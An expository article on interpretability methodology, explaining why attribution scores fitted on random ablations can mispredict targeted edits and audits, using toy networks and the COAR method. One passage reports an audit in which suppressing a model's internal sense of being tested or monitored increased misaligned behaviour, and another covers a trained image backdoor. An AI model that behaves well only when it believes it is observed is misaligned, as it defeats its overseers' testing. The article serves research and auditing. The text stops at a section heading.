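# When interpretability findings from random ablations fail to predict targeted interventions

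## Ablations, attribution models and targeted interventions

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain a trained neural network by what happens inside it. Researchers can inspect every number in a network, but there are millions or billions of them and hardly any has an obvious meaning. So researchers often disable part of the network, run it again and record what changes. After enough trials, they can estimate which parts matter for which outputs.

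An engineer may want to use these estimates to remove an unwanted behaviour by switching off the parts responsible for it. An auditor may want to use them to find out whether a small internal change would bring out a dangerous behaviour. Both uses involve *targeted interventions*, which are chosen or optimized to produce a particular effect, but the estimates may come from disabling parts at random.

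### Components, ablation and patching

A *component* is any part of a network that the researcher treats as one unit. In an image classifier, it might be a convolution filter, a small grid of weights that scans the picture for one local pattern. In a language model, it might be a neuron, or an attention head, which moves information from one word position to another.

There is no single correct way to divide a network into components, and the choice affects the findings. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) divided the same language models in two ways, into 234 to 1,188 large components and into 229,376 to 350,208 neurons. In each case they looked for *circuits*, subsets of components that supposedly carry out a given behaviour. With the large components, disabling a task's own circuit hurt that task only slightly more than disabling another task's circuit did (by 0.7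 or 5.4 percentage points of accuracy, depending on how they chose the circuit). With neurons, disabling the task's own circuit hurt it far more than disabling any other task's circuit did.

*Ablation* disables a component by overwriting its weights or its output with an uninformative value. Take a made-up network that scores photographs for whether they show a zebra. It has four components:

- A and B each output 1 if there are stripes in the photograph, and 0 otherwise.
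- D reads A and B, and outputs 1 if at least one of them does.
- E outputs 1 if there is grass.

The model labels an image "zebra" when the score, 3D + E, is above 2. On a photograph of a zebra standing on grass, all four components output 1, so the score is 4. Setting D to zero lowers the score to 1, and the photograph loses the label. Setting A to zero doesn't change the score, because B still outputs 1 and D only requires one of the two to be active.

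*Patching* replaces an internal activation (the value a component outputs during a run) with the one the network produced on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure for a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on the Colosseum sentence with one activation overwritten by its saved counterpart, records how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeats this for the other activations. Both sentences are in English and concern the location of a landmark, so the swap mostly picks out the parts of the model that respond to *which* landmark it is.

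The zebra network shows how patching differs from ablation. Suppose the second photograph shows a horse on grass, which scores 1. Patching E from the horse run into the zebra run changes nothing, because E outputs 1 in both, whereas zeroing E lowers the score by 1. The direction of patching also matters. Copying A's output from the horse run into the zebra run leaves the score at 4, so A looks irrelevant, but copying it from the zebra run into the horse run raises the score from 1 to 4, so A looks decisive. Heimersheim and Nanda use the same either-or wiring to explain that the first direction tests whether a component is necessary and the second tests whether it is sufficient, and that redundant components can be sufficient without being necessary.

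*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) points out that patching changes one computation on one input, while an ablation that overwrites weights changes every computation the network performs afterwards. The paper constructs pairs of inputs on which patching any one of the relevant components flips the decision, but ablating any one of them does not.

### Replacement values

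The *replacement value* is what an ablation writes in place of the original. Four kinds are common:

- **Zero:** the number 0, whatever the component normally outputs.
- **Mean:** the component's average output over some set of inputs.
- **Resampled:** the component's output on another input, drawn at random.
- **Optimized constant:** the one fixed value that does the least damage to the network's performance on the task.

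Li and Janson (2024) introduced the optimized constant in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. It has no formula, so researchers search for it by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting the value to lower the error. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts the search from the mean and allows up to 1,000 steps.

Li and Janson compared the four methods on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters, using sentences that the model should complete with one of two names mentioned earlier. For the median component, the optimized constant caused only 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean. All four methods erase everything the component carried about the particular input, so Li and Janson attribute the excess damage to "spoofing", in which the replacement value itself gives later parts of the network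 misleading information. Spoofing may therefore account for most of a large effect under zero ablation.

Zeroing an attention head can be implemented incorrectly, so knowing only that researchers zeroed each head is not enough to predict which heads will appear most important. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared a naive implementation with a corrected one, which acts before the matrix that mixes the heads' outputs, on the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. On a copying task, the two implementations' effects were practically uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

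### The function that the experiments estimate

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) defines f(z, C′) as the model's output on input z after every component in the set C′ is ablated, so f(z, ∅) is the output of the intact model. The output is a single number. For image classifiers, the paper uses the margin, which is the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any wrong class, so a positive margin means a correct answer. In the zebra network, f(z, ∅) = 4, f(z, {A}) = 4 and f(z, {A, B}) = 1.

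The notation omits some things that must stay fixed for f to be well defined. Studies often leave the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution implicit, according to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), and all three affect the result. The input z matters too. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), making attention uniform reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average on inputs like those in training, but had substantial effects on unfamiliar inputs. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24.

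A network with N components has 2^N possible sets C′, far too many to measure. An *attribution model* is a simple function g that estimates f(z, C′) for any of them. It is usually a sum with one score per component:

g(C′) = b + (the sum of the scores w of all components left intact)

The researcher obtains the scores by ablating a sample of sets, measuring the output each time and fitting b and the w's to the results. The *fitting distribution* is the probability distribution from which those sets are drawn. COAR, the method of Shah and colleagues, draws uniformly from all sets of one fixed size.

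Suppose the researcher either leaves the zebra network intact or zeroes one component, with all five cases equally likely. The network scores 4 when intact and 4, 4, 1 and 3 when A, B, D and E are ablated, respectively. An attribution model with b = 0 and attribution scores of 0 for A, 0 for B, 3 for D and 1 for E reproduces all five results exactly, which is a perfect fit by the usual standard.

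### An average, a selected point and a worst case

Whether g is good enough depends on the use. Describing how the network responds to random damage requires g to be close to f on average over the fitting distribution. That condition is met here, since the mean score over the five cases is 3.2 and g gives 3.2. However, a large error on a rare set barely changes such an average.

Attribution predicts how a given ablation would change the output. Editing, as Shah and colleagues observe, is the inverse problem of finding an ablation that would change the output in a given way. They count an edit as effective only if it changes the output a lot on the target inputs and little on a set of reference inputs. The engineer uses g to search for a promising set C\*, but whether the edit works depends on the value of f at that single selected point.

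In the zebra network, an engineer who wants to remove the label would pick D. The attribution model g predicts a score of 1 for this edit, and the edited network does give 1. But suppose the engineer can edit only A, B and E. g predicts a score of 4 after zeroing A and B together, so the engineer passes over that pair, even though zeroing it would have removed the label.

An audit claim tends to be even harder, because it often has the form "no intervention of this kind has that effect", or |f(z, C′) − f(z, ∅)| ≤ δ for *every* set C′ in some class, where δ is the largest change the auditor will tolerate. One exception refutes a worst-case claim like this. An auditor who trusted g would conclude that zeroing components can never remove the zebra label if D is left intact, because the lowest score g predicts for any such set is 3, but zeroing A and B together does remove it.

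Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how to prove a worst-case claim about a circuit. They require the circuit's output to stay within a fixed tolerance of the full network's output for every combination of values that the rest of the network can produce over a continuous region of inputs. Sampling cannot establish this, so they use verification software that proves bounds over the whole region at once. They test the method on standard vision models from the verification literature, which are far smaller than current language models.

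Audits of large models instead rely on selected interventions. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined whether the model's good behaviour depended on internal representations of being tested. The company derived three activation directions, related to testing, to monitoring and to behaving differently when observed, and suppressed them during automated audits. This moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with human misuse, but had limited effects on power-seeking and self-preservation. For comparison, Anthropic also steered the model with random directions derived from pairs of innocuous sentences on topics such as trains.

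Those random directions are a control for how much steering disturbs the model regardless of content. Li and Subramani similarly compare each circuit with a random set of the same size and mix of component types. Such a control helps show that the chosen intervention differs from random ones, but it gives little reason to think that no other direction would do worse. The experiment also covered only three directions, at one strength, in an early version of the model.

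### A change in the set and a change in the value

A targeted intervention can depart from the fitting distribution in two ways, and it helps to keep them apart.

One is a change in which components the intervention alters. The zebra network fails in this way because the fitting data contained only single ablations and the chosen intervention was a pair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in GPT-2 small. Three attention heads help the model complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The intact model favours the right name over the wrong one by a margin of 2.57, and ablating all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

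Removing components one at a time can also overstate the effect of removing them together. Hadad and colleagues give a toy circuit in which two components compute the same thing and cancel each other out. Removing either one breaks the circuit, but removing both does not.

A targeted ablation can fall outside the distribution used to fit an attribution model because of its size alone. For an image classifier with 22,720 filters, Shah and colleagues fitted their scores to ablations of 5% of the filters (1,136) at a time. One of their edits ablates only eight filters, so the fitting distribution could never have produced it.

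The other departure is a change in *what the intervention writes*. E looks harmless in the zebra network because zero, mean and resampled values all lie between 0 and 1, and none can bring the score below 3. But writing −2 into E makes the score 3 − 2 = 1, so the label disappears. The fitting data included the set {E} but not the value −2, which is also an *off-distribution activation*, an internal state that the network does not produce on ordinary inputs. Anthropic's steering is a change of this kind, as is any edit that rewrites a component's weights to do something new.

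Collecting more of one kind of data does not make up for lacking the other. Zeroing every possible set of components would reveal the pair {A, B} but not the effect of −2. Trying every possible value in A alone would never reveal the pair, because B keeps D switched on.

An estimate fitted to random ablations sometimes predicts the effect of a deliberately chosen intervention, as when the zebra scores single out D. At other times it is exact on all of its own data but wrong about the one case that matters, and the error can't be detected from the fit. Anyone relying on such a finding needs to know which facts about the network, the fitting distribution and the intended intervention determine whether the prediction holds, and which of those facts they can check beforehand. Transportability theory, a part of causal inference, deals with this kind of problem. It concerns when an effect measured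 in one setting can stand in for the effect in another, or help to compute it.

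## Fitting scores on random ablations and choosing an edit from them

Shah and colleagues fit an attribution model with a method they call COAR ("component attribution via regression"). A second procedure, COAR-EDIT, uses the fitted scores to choose which components to disable. Their experiments therefore include both random ablations, used to fit and test the scores, and chosen ablations, meant to change a network's behaviour.

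Methods older than COAR also replace a complicated function with a sum of scores. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), an overview of attribution methods, likens COAR to LIME, which scores the features of an input, and to datamodels, which score the examples in a training set.

### From random ablations to scores

COAR works on one input at a time. For an image z and a network of N components, the researcher:

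1. draws a random set C₁ that contains a fixed fraction α of the components, with every set of that size equally likely;
2. sets the weights of those components to zero, runs the network on z and records the correct-class margin f(z, C₁);
3. repeats this with fresh random sets until there are m results;
4. finds the constant b and the scores w₁, …, w_N that fit the results best.

"Best" means that they minimize the total squared error

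Σⱼ [ b + (the sum of wᵢ over all components i left intact by Cⱼ) − f(z, Cⱼ) ]²

where j runs over the m ablations. This is ordinary linear regression. It uses no information about how the components are wired together, so it works for any model whose parts a researcher can switch off.

The main experiments used three image classifiers, the convolutional networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small images in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection in 1,000 classes.

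| Network and data | Components | Ablated at a time | Ablations measured (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% (about 231) | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% (1,136) | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% (about 4,147) | 200,000 |

Shah and colleagues chose the fraction of components to ablate by looking at how quickly each network deteriorates under random ablation. They wanted the ablated network to keep working and its outputs to stay correlated with the intact network's. Ablating 15% of components significantly reduced the accuracy of the ResNets, but not of the vision transformer.

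The fraction of filters ablated also affects what a score means. At 5%, each ResNet-50 filter is ablated in about 5,000 of the 100,000 runs, along with 1,135 others each time. Its score is therefore its average effect in networks that have already lost 5% of their filters, which may differ from its effect in the intact network.

The zebra network shows how much this can matter. Fitted on single ablations, its scores were 0 for A, 0 for B, 3 for D and 1 for E. Suppose the researcher zeroes two components at a time instead. The six possible pairs give these results:

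| Zeroed | Network's score | Prediction of the new fit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2 |
| A and D | 1 | 0.5 |
| B and D | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and E | 3 | 2.5 |
| B and E | 3 | 2.5 |
| D and E | 0 | 1 |

The new fit has b = 0 and scores of 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B, 2 for D and 0 for E. E used to rank above A and B but now ranks below them, because the data include a case in which both stripe detectors are missing. An engineer who wants to remove the label without touching D would now pick A and B, which works. But the fit is no longer exact, and it underestimates the damage from removing A and B together.

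Ablating the same number of components every time has a side effect. The researcher could add 1 to all four scores and subtract 2 from b, and the six predictions would stay the same, because each ablation leaves exactly two components intact. But the predicted score of the *intact* network would rise from 3 to 5. (It is really 4.)

The same goes for any network. If every fitting set has k components, adding a constant c to all the scores and subtracting c(N − k) from b leaves the predictions for sets of that size unchanged, but changes the prediction for a set of s components by c(k − s). So the squared-error formula determines how the components compare with one another, but not the overall level of g at other sizes. A solver will still return a single answer, for instance because it penalizes large scores, but the data don't determine which one. Adding one measurement of the intact network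 would determine c.

### Predicting new random ablations

Shah and colleagues compared COAR with simpler ways of obtaining scores. The *leave-one-out* baseline ablates each component alone and takes the drop in output as its score:

wᵢ = f(z, ∅) − f(z, {i})

(They subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the sign.) For the zebra network, this gives the same scores as the fit on single ablations. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that ablating one component can understate its importance when later components compensate, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

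The gradient baseline takes even less compute because it requires no ablations. It multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to a component's weights by the change that ablation would make to those weights. This gives a first-order approximation to the leave-one-out effect, which is accurate if the output changes almost linearly as the weights go to zero. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) provides some support for using gradients to predict the effects of single ablations. It ablated individual learned features in four language models, and gradient-based predictions matched the sign of the real effect far more often than predictions from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations.

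To test the scores, Shah and colleagues ablated new random sets and computed the *held-out correlation*, the correlation between predicted and measured outputs on ablations not used in fitting. They did this separately for each test image and averaged the results. In the first row for each network, the ablated fraction is the same as in the fit.

| Network | Ablated in the test | COAR | Leave-one-out | Gradient |
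|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| | 12.5% | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| | 15% | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| | 7.5% | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| | 10% | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5% | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| | 7.5% | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| | 10% | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

Two further baselines, which Shah and colleagues adapted from earlier work on the importance of neurons, never got above 0.11.

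COAR has the highest correlation in every comparison, by a wide margin on the ResNets. But a correlation of 0.65 means that the scores account for only about 42% of the variation in the margin from one random set to another (0.65² ≈ 0.42). The rest comes from interactions that a sum cannot represent and from error in estimating 22,720 scores from 100,000 results. Shah and colleagues describe the decline at larger fractions as graceful. That fits ResNet-18, where they made the fraction 1.5 times as large, but on ResNet-50, where they doubled it, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.48.

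On ResNet-50, leave-one-out requires 22,720 ablations, one for each filter. COAR still predicted better than leave-one-out when Shah and colleagues cut its data to a fifth, or 20,000 ablations, so its advantage doesn't come from more computation alone.

But the test also favours COAR because the sets of filters it ablates resemble those Shah and colleagues used to fit COAR's scores. Leave-one-out measures the effect of ablating each filter in an otherwise intact network, and the test then adds up more than a thousand of those effects. Leave-one-out's poor results when 1,136 filters are ablated are therefore weak evidence about how well it would do with eight.

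COAR also works on language models. Shah and colleagues divided GPT-2 into 64,512 weight vectors and fitted scores on ablations of 2.5% of them, using short children's stories as inputs and the average margin over the words of a story as the output. For Phi-2, a Microsoft model, they used 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors, the same fraction, and yes-or-no questions about a passage of text. The correlations were:

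| Ablated in the test | GPT-2 | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 2.5% (as fitted) | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.66 |

These are among the few reported tests that ablate a smaller fraction of components than the scores were fitted on, as the edits do. The correlation doesn't drop at these smaller fractions, which is encouraging, but 1% of GPT-2's components is still a large number, about 645.

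In an appendix, Shah and colleagues tested the effect of the fitted fraction more directly. For ResNet-50, they fitted one set of scores on ablations of 5% and another on ablations of 10%, then tested both over a range of fractions. The 5% scores better predicted the effects of small ablations, and the 10% scores better predicted the effects of large ones. They conclude that scores do best on ablations similar to those used in the fit.

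The GPT-2 correlation is highest at 1% rather than at the fitted 2.5%, which doesn't necessarily contradict the appendix result, because small ablations may be easier to predict whatever the scores. The GPT-2 figures compare one set of scores across tests of different difficulty, while the appendix compares two sets of scores on the same test and so isolates the effect of the fitting distribution. The appendix result implies that someone who plans to ablate a handful of components would probably do better with scores fitted on ablations of less than 5%.

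The scores carried over from one kind of ablation to another in a further test on ResNet-18. Shah and colleagues halved the activations of the ablated components instead of zeroing the weights, and refitted. These scores also predicted the results of zeroing, and they closely resembled the scores from zeroing. Both operations weaken a component, so this is a mild change in what the intervention writes. (Zeroing doesn't remove a component either, as the paper remarks, but shifts what later components receive.)

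All these tests use random sets, because changing the fraction changes only how many components are ablated, not how they are chosen. The correlation also doesn't detect some errors. It would be the same if g predicted every change at twice its true size, or if all its predictions were too high by the same amount. In particular, it can't detect a wrong value of the constant c, because all the sets in one test have the same size.

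### COAR-EDIT

COAR-EDIT uses the scores to search for an edit that affects the *target* images but not the *reference* images. It has three steps.

First, the researcher fits COAR scores for every target image and every reference image. Usually a few dozen images are enough.

Second, the researcher computes a t-statistic for each component i:

τᵢ = (μᵢ(T) − μᵢ(R)) / √( σᵢ²(T)/|T| + σᵢ²(R)/|R| )

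Here μᵢ(T) and σᵢ²(T) are the mean and variance of the component's scores over the target images, |T| is the number of those images, and R is the set of reference images. The statistic is large and positive if the component consistently supports the right answer more on the targets than on the references.

Third, the researcher ablates the k components with the highest τ ("top-k") to lower the margin on the targets. To raise the margin, the researcher instead ablates the k with the lowest τ ("bottom-k"), since these push the network away from the right answer.

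A high τ means that a filter's effect is selective and consistent, but the effect can still be small. In a made-up example with ten target images and 50 reference images, filter P has an average score of 0.3 on the targets and 0.1 on the references, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. Filter Q has averages of 0.5 and 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in both groups. Q's averages differ by more, but its τ is only about 1.4, compared with about 5.8 for P, so COAR-EDIT would select P first.

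The procedure also treats the components separately. The researcher doesn't have to compute g for the chosen set or check whether the k components duplicate or counteract one another. The scores don't determine k either. Shah and colleagues tune it, and in the experiments on underperforming groups they selected it by measuring accuracy on a validation set.

### Five editing tasks

Shah and colleagues tried COAR-EDIT on five tasks:

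| Task | Components ablated | Result on the targets | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one misclassified photograph | 3 of 22,720 | "keyboard" becomes "ballpoint pen" | average margin unchanged |
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | accuracy falls from 66% to 20% | overall accuracy preserved |
| Help the worst-served group, Waterbirds | 210 of 22,720 | accuracy rises from 64% to 83% | average accuracy preserved |
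| Help the worst-served group, CelebA | 26 of 22,720 | accuracy rises from 47% to 85% | test accuracy falls by 5% |
| Disable a backdoor | 25 of 2,344 | accuracy rises from 37% to 84% | change of at most 1% on clean images |
| Resist misleading text in images | 300 of 82,944 | accuracy rises from 51% to 89% | clean images unaffected |

Shah and colleagues could correct every misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set, using a separate edit for each, and the median drop in accuracy was at most 0.2%. They could also make the network misclassify images it had classified correctly.

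An unchanged average can hide large changes on individual images, though. In the figures that Shah and colleagues print, the ballpoint-pen edit raised the margin on some other validation images by as much as 3.59 and lowered it on others by as much as 5.44. Those images tended to look like the edited one, with pen-like objects in them. Rises and falls cancel in the plotted average margin, but they would count under the paper's formal definition of an effective edit, which limits the average *absolute* change on the reference images.

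For the class "chain-link fence", COAR-EDIT needed ten target images and 50 reference images. The edit also worked on a collection of sketches, which were unlike the images used to find it. Accuracy on fences fell from 54.9% to 27.5%, while overall accuracy stayed at 24.5%. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment on three more classes (folding chairs, military uniforms and revolvers) and greatly reduced accuracy on each by ablating 15 filters.

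Waterbirds and CelebA are standard tests for classifiers that learn a misleading shortcut. In Waterbirds, most water birds in the training data appear against water, and the network does badly on water birds shown against land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and the network does badly on blond men because most blond people in the training data are women.

In the backdoor experiment, the researchers added a small blue square to half of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset. The network learned to associate the square with aeroplanes, and adding the square to test pictures cut its accuracy from 89% to 37%. Ablating 25 filters reversed most of this drop. It also raised the correlation between the network's outputs on the same pictures with and without the square from 0.41 to 0.92, so the square now had much less effect on the output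 for each picture.

The last task used CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Writing "taxi" across a picture of a household object can make CLIP label it a taxi. Shah and colleagues used images with digitally added text to choose 300 components to edit. That edit raised accuracy on photographs of objects with real written labels from 54% to 86%.

### Fitted on 1,136 filters, applied to eight

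The edit that made ResNet-50 forget fences ablated eight filters, while each random ablation used to fit the scores ablated 1,136, or 142 times as many. The other edits for which the paper gives a fitting fraction also ablated fewer components than the random ablations did: 26 filters against 1,136 for CelebA, 210 against 1,136 for Waterbirds, and 300 components against about 2,490 for CLIP.

The fitting data contain almost no information about those eight filters as a group. Each run ablates a random set of 1,136 filters, which includes 0.4 of the eight on average. Any particular two of the eight are ablated together in about 250 of the 100,000 runs. The chance that a single run ablates all eight is about 4 in 100 billion, and such a run would also ablate 1,128 other filters.

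The edit nevertheless worked, and probably not by luck. Zeroing a random 1% of ResNet-18's filters causes only a small drop in accuracy, so zeroing eight random filters out of 22,720 is unlikely to lower accuracy on one class by 46 percentage points and spare the rest.

A likelier explanation is that the edit doesn't need very accurate scores. The top-ranked filters must support the recognition of fences in the intact network, and their effects must not cancel when they are removed together. But g doesn't have to predict the right margin for the edited network, since scores that are all wrong by the same factor would give the same list.

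The location of the filters may also help. Shah and colleagues pooled the edits that corrected single ImageNet errors and found that most of the ablated filters were in the last few layers, with more than a quarter in the final convolutions of the last group of layers. Less computation follows these filters to compensate for their loss, so their effects may depend less on what else is ablated.

Measuring success by accuracy can also hide errors in g's predictions, because accuracy depends only on whether each margin is above or below zero. Suppose a fence picture has a margin of 1, and g predicts that the margin will fall by 2, but it falls by 4. The prediction is off by a factor of two, but the network gets the picture wrong either way.

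A stricter test, and an easy one to run, would be to compute the predicted margin g(C\*) for the eight chosen filters on each fence picture and plot it against the measured margin f(z, C\*). Shah and colleagues do not report this comparison for any of the five tasks. They show that the chosen sets have the intended effect and, separately, that g predicts the effects of random sets, but not that g predicts the effects of the chosen sets.

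Nor do they report any edits based on leave-one-out scores, which would show whether fitting on random sets was necessary. Leave-one-out measures each filter in the intact network, and removing eight filters is much closer to removing one than to removing 1,136, so it could plausibly find a list that works just as well. But it would give low scores to filters that back each other up, as it does to A and B in the zebra network. The correlations of 0.65 and 0.34 come from random sets of 1,136 filters, so they can't show whether leave-one-out would work as well for choosing an edit.

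These gaps may matter little to an engineer who can run the edited network, measure the effect directly, try another k, and discard any edit that fails. The scores then only have to produce a list worth testing. More is required of the scores if someone wants to predict the size of an effect before making the edit, or to know whether any other set of filters would have a larger effect. Success with eight filters from the top of the list provides little evidence on either point, and none that the low-scoring filters are harmless in combination.

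### Later uses of the method

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) come closest to making the missing comparison in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*. They studied which attention heads carry information from the image to the text in ten models that answer questions about images. The models had to name the main object in a photograph.

They first tried leave-one-out, blocking the flow of image information through one head at a time. They replaced what the head reads from the image with an average over 100 other images. Few heads mattered on their own. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the ten models, in 80% of cases no head accounted for more than 5% of the output.

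So they used COAR's recipe. For each image, they blocked a random 75% of the heads, recorded the model's raw score for the correct word, repeated this 10,000 times, and ran a regression on 80% of the results. On the remaining 20%, the correlation between predicted and recorded scores was at least 0.88 for every model. Each image took about 0.81 hours on one graphics processor, or some 160 hours for a set of 200.

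Kim and colleagues then ran two tests of the scores on chosen sets of heads. In the first, they blocked all heads and restored them in order of score, highest first, until the output exceeded 80% of its normal value. In the second, they started with all heads working and blocked them in the same order until the output fell below 20%. They repeated both tests with heads ordered randomly, by attention to the image, and by leave-one-out effect. Ordering by regression score required the fewest heads in both tests on all ten models.

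This is direct evidence that a ranking from random ablations can beat a leave-one-out ranking at choosing what to ablate. The experiment's design limits how far this applies to edits like those of Shah and colleagues. The task is spread across the heads, which is when leave-one-out does worst, and in the restoring test the model has lost most of its heads, so the chosen sets are similar in size to the fitting sets. The experiment also compares numbers of heads, so it doesn't show how closely the regression predicted the measured output on the chosen sets.

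The fraction of heads blocked mattered here too. Kim and colleagues varied it from 12.5% to 87.5% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that scores fitted with more than half of the heads blocked gave shorter lists. Their explanation is that blocking many heads at once reduces the influence of interactions. The zebra network suggests a more specific account. When most heads are missing, a head's backups are usually missing too, so the regression can detect what the head contributes. The interactions remain, and g still has no term for them, but the scores now average over cases where the backups are missing. In Shah and colleagues' work, small edits seemed to need scores fitted on small sets, but for a behaviour that many components share, fitting on larger sets may lead to better edits.

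In the same results, blocking the behaviour took far more heads than restoring it, and the gap grew with model size. Kim and colleagues attribute this to redundant heads. An editor who wants to remove a behaviour may therefore need to target many more heads than the few that can produce most of it.

*Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) applies the same method to image generators, using a linear model to estimate how much each component contributes to a concept. It considers amplifying components instead of zeroing them, but notes that the size of the change would then be hard to choose. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) ablates steps in a language model's written reasoning instead of parts of the model, and fits a regression to the probabilities of the later steps. The number of runs grows only linearly with the number of steps.

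*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) scores attention heads by how strongly each one's output favours one answer over another, and sums these scores over a set of heads. It does not assume that the sum equals the effect of intervening on the set, because later processing can be nonlinear. It therefore uses the scores to rank the heads and measures the effect separately, by ablating or replacing all the selected heads in a single run.

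## Why accuracy on random ablations can miss the chosen one

Edits based on Shah and colleagues' scores for ResNet-50 worked even though the scores had a held-out correlation of only 0.65. Conversely, an attribution model can have a held-out correlation of 0.99 and still be badly wrong about the one set of components someone chooses to ablate.

Predictions that are accurate on random ablations can fail on the chosen set for three reasons. The components may interact, but so rarely under random ablation that a model can fit the data well without including the interaction. Choosing the set with the highest predicted effect may select for the largest prediction errors. Or the random ablations used for fitting may never include sets like the chosen one. Collecting more random ablations reliably reduces only the errors caused by noise in the scores.

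### Rare interactions

An *interaction* is the part of the joint effect of several ablations that is not the sum of their separate effects. Suppose two components back each other up, so that ablating both lowers the output by 1 and ablating either one alone does nothing. A researcher ablates each of them independently with probability p. Let x₁ be 1 in runs that ablate one component and 0 in all other runs, and let x₂ do the same for its partner. The fall in output is then x₁x₂, which splits into a sum of scores and a remainder:

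x₁x₂ = (p·x₁ + p·x₂ − p²) + (x₁ − p)(x₂ − p)

The remainder averages zero and is uncorrelated with both x₁ and x₂, so no choice of scores can capture any of it. The best linear fit is therefore the part in the first brackets. With p = 0.05, it gives each component a score of 0.05 and predicts a fall of 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0025 = 0.0975 when both are ablated, but the real fall is 1.

The held-out error gives little hint of this. Its root mean square is p(1 − p) = 0.0475, because only one run in 400 ablates both components. (Predicting "no change" every time would give 0.05, so the fit has learned almost nothing about the pair.)

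If the pair were the whole network, the correlation would be low, about 0.31. Now suppose the rest of the network adds an independent amount with a variance of 0.1, which the scores capture perfectly. The output then has a variance of 0.1025, of which the fit accounts for 0.1002, so the held-out correlation is √(0.1002/0.1025), or about 0.99.

The ablation probability changes both the prediction and the error:

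| Chance of ablating each component | Predicted fall for the pair (really 1) | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

So the fit has its lowest error on random ablations in the same cases where it predicts the pair worst. Larger backup groups make this more extreme. If three components back one another up and p is 0.05, the error on random ablations drops to 0.011, and the predicted fall from ablating all three drops to 0.007.

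Heavier ablation captures more of a backup pair's effect, which fits the results of Kim and colleagues. At p = 0.5, the scores account for two-thirds of the variance that the pair produces, compared with a tenth at p = 0.05. But the fit at p = 0.5 also gives each component a score of 0.5, which wrongly implies that ablating it alone in an intact network would have an effect.

Running more ablations doesn't help here. The figure of 0.0975 is what least squares converges to with unlimited data.

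### Choosing the largest errors

The opposite case has no interactions and a lot of noise. Suppose that none of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters affects some output, and that the fitted scores are pure error, independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. An engineer picks the eight filters with the highest scores.

Among that many draws from a normal distribution, the largest is about 4.0s on average and the eighth largest about 3.4s, and the top eight add up to about 29s. The attribution model therefore predicts a fall of about 29s from an edit that has no effect. The typical error for eight filters picked at random would be √8 × s, or 2.8s, so selection makes the error about ten times as large.

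Whether 29s is a lot depends on the amount of data. In ordinary least squares with m ablations of a fraction α of N components,

s ≈ σ / √((m − N) · α(1 − α))

where σ is the standard deviation of whatever the scores cannot explain. For the ResNet-50 fit (m = 100,000 and α = 0.05), s comes to about σ/61, so the top eight scores would promise an effect of about 0.48σ where there is none. With 400,000 ablations this would shrink to about 0.22σ. That is far from negligible in either case, but an effect several times σ could not be an artefact of this kind. Averaging scores over several images, as COAR-EDIT does, reduces the noise further if the errors on different images are independent.

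Real scores mix true effects with errors. If both are normally distributed around zero, with standard deviation t for the true effects and s for the errors, then a filter's expected true effect is its score multiplied by t²/(t² + s²). When t equals s, the chosen filters have, on average, half the effect that the attribution model predicts. They may still be the best ones to choose, and running the edit will reveal the shortfall.

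Errors in g matter more in an audit, because searching g for large effects finds the sets it overestimates and misses the ones it underestimates, such as a backup pair. The auditor then has no reason to test the missed sets, and so doesn't discover the error.

### Missing overlap

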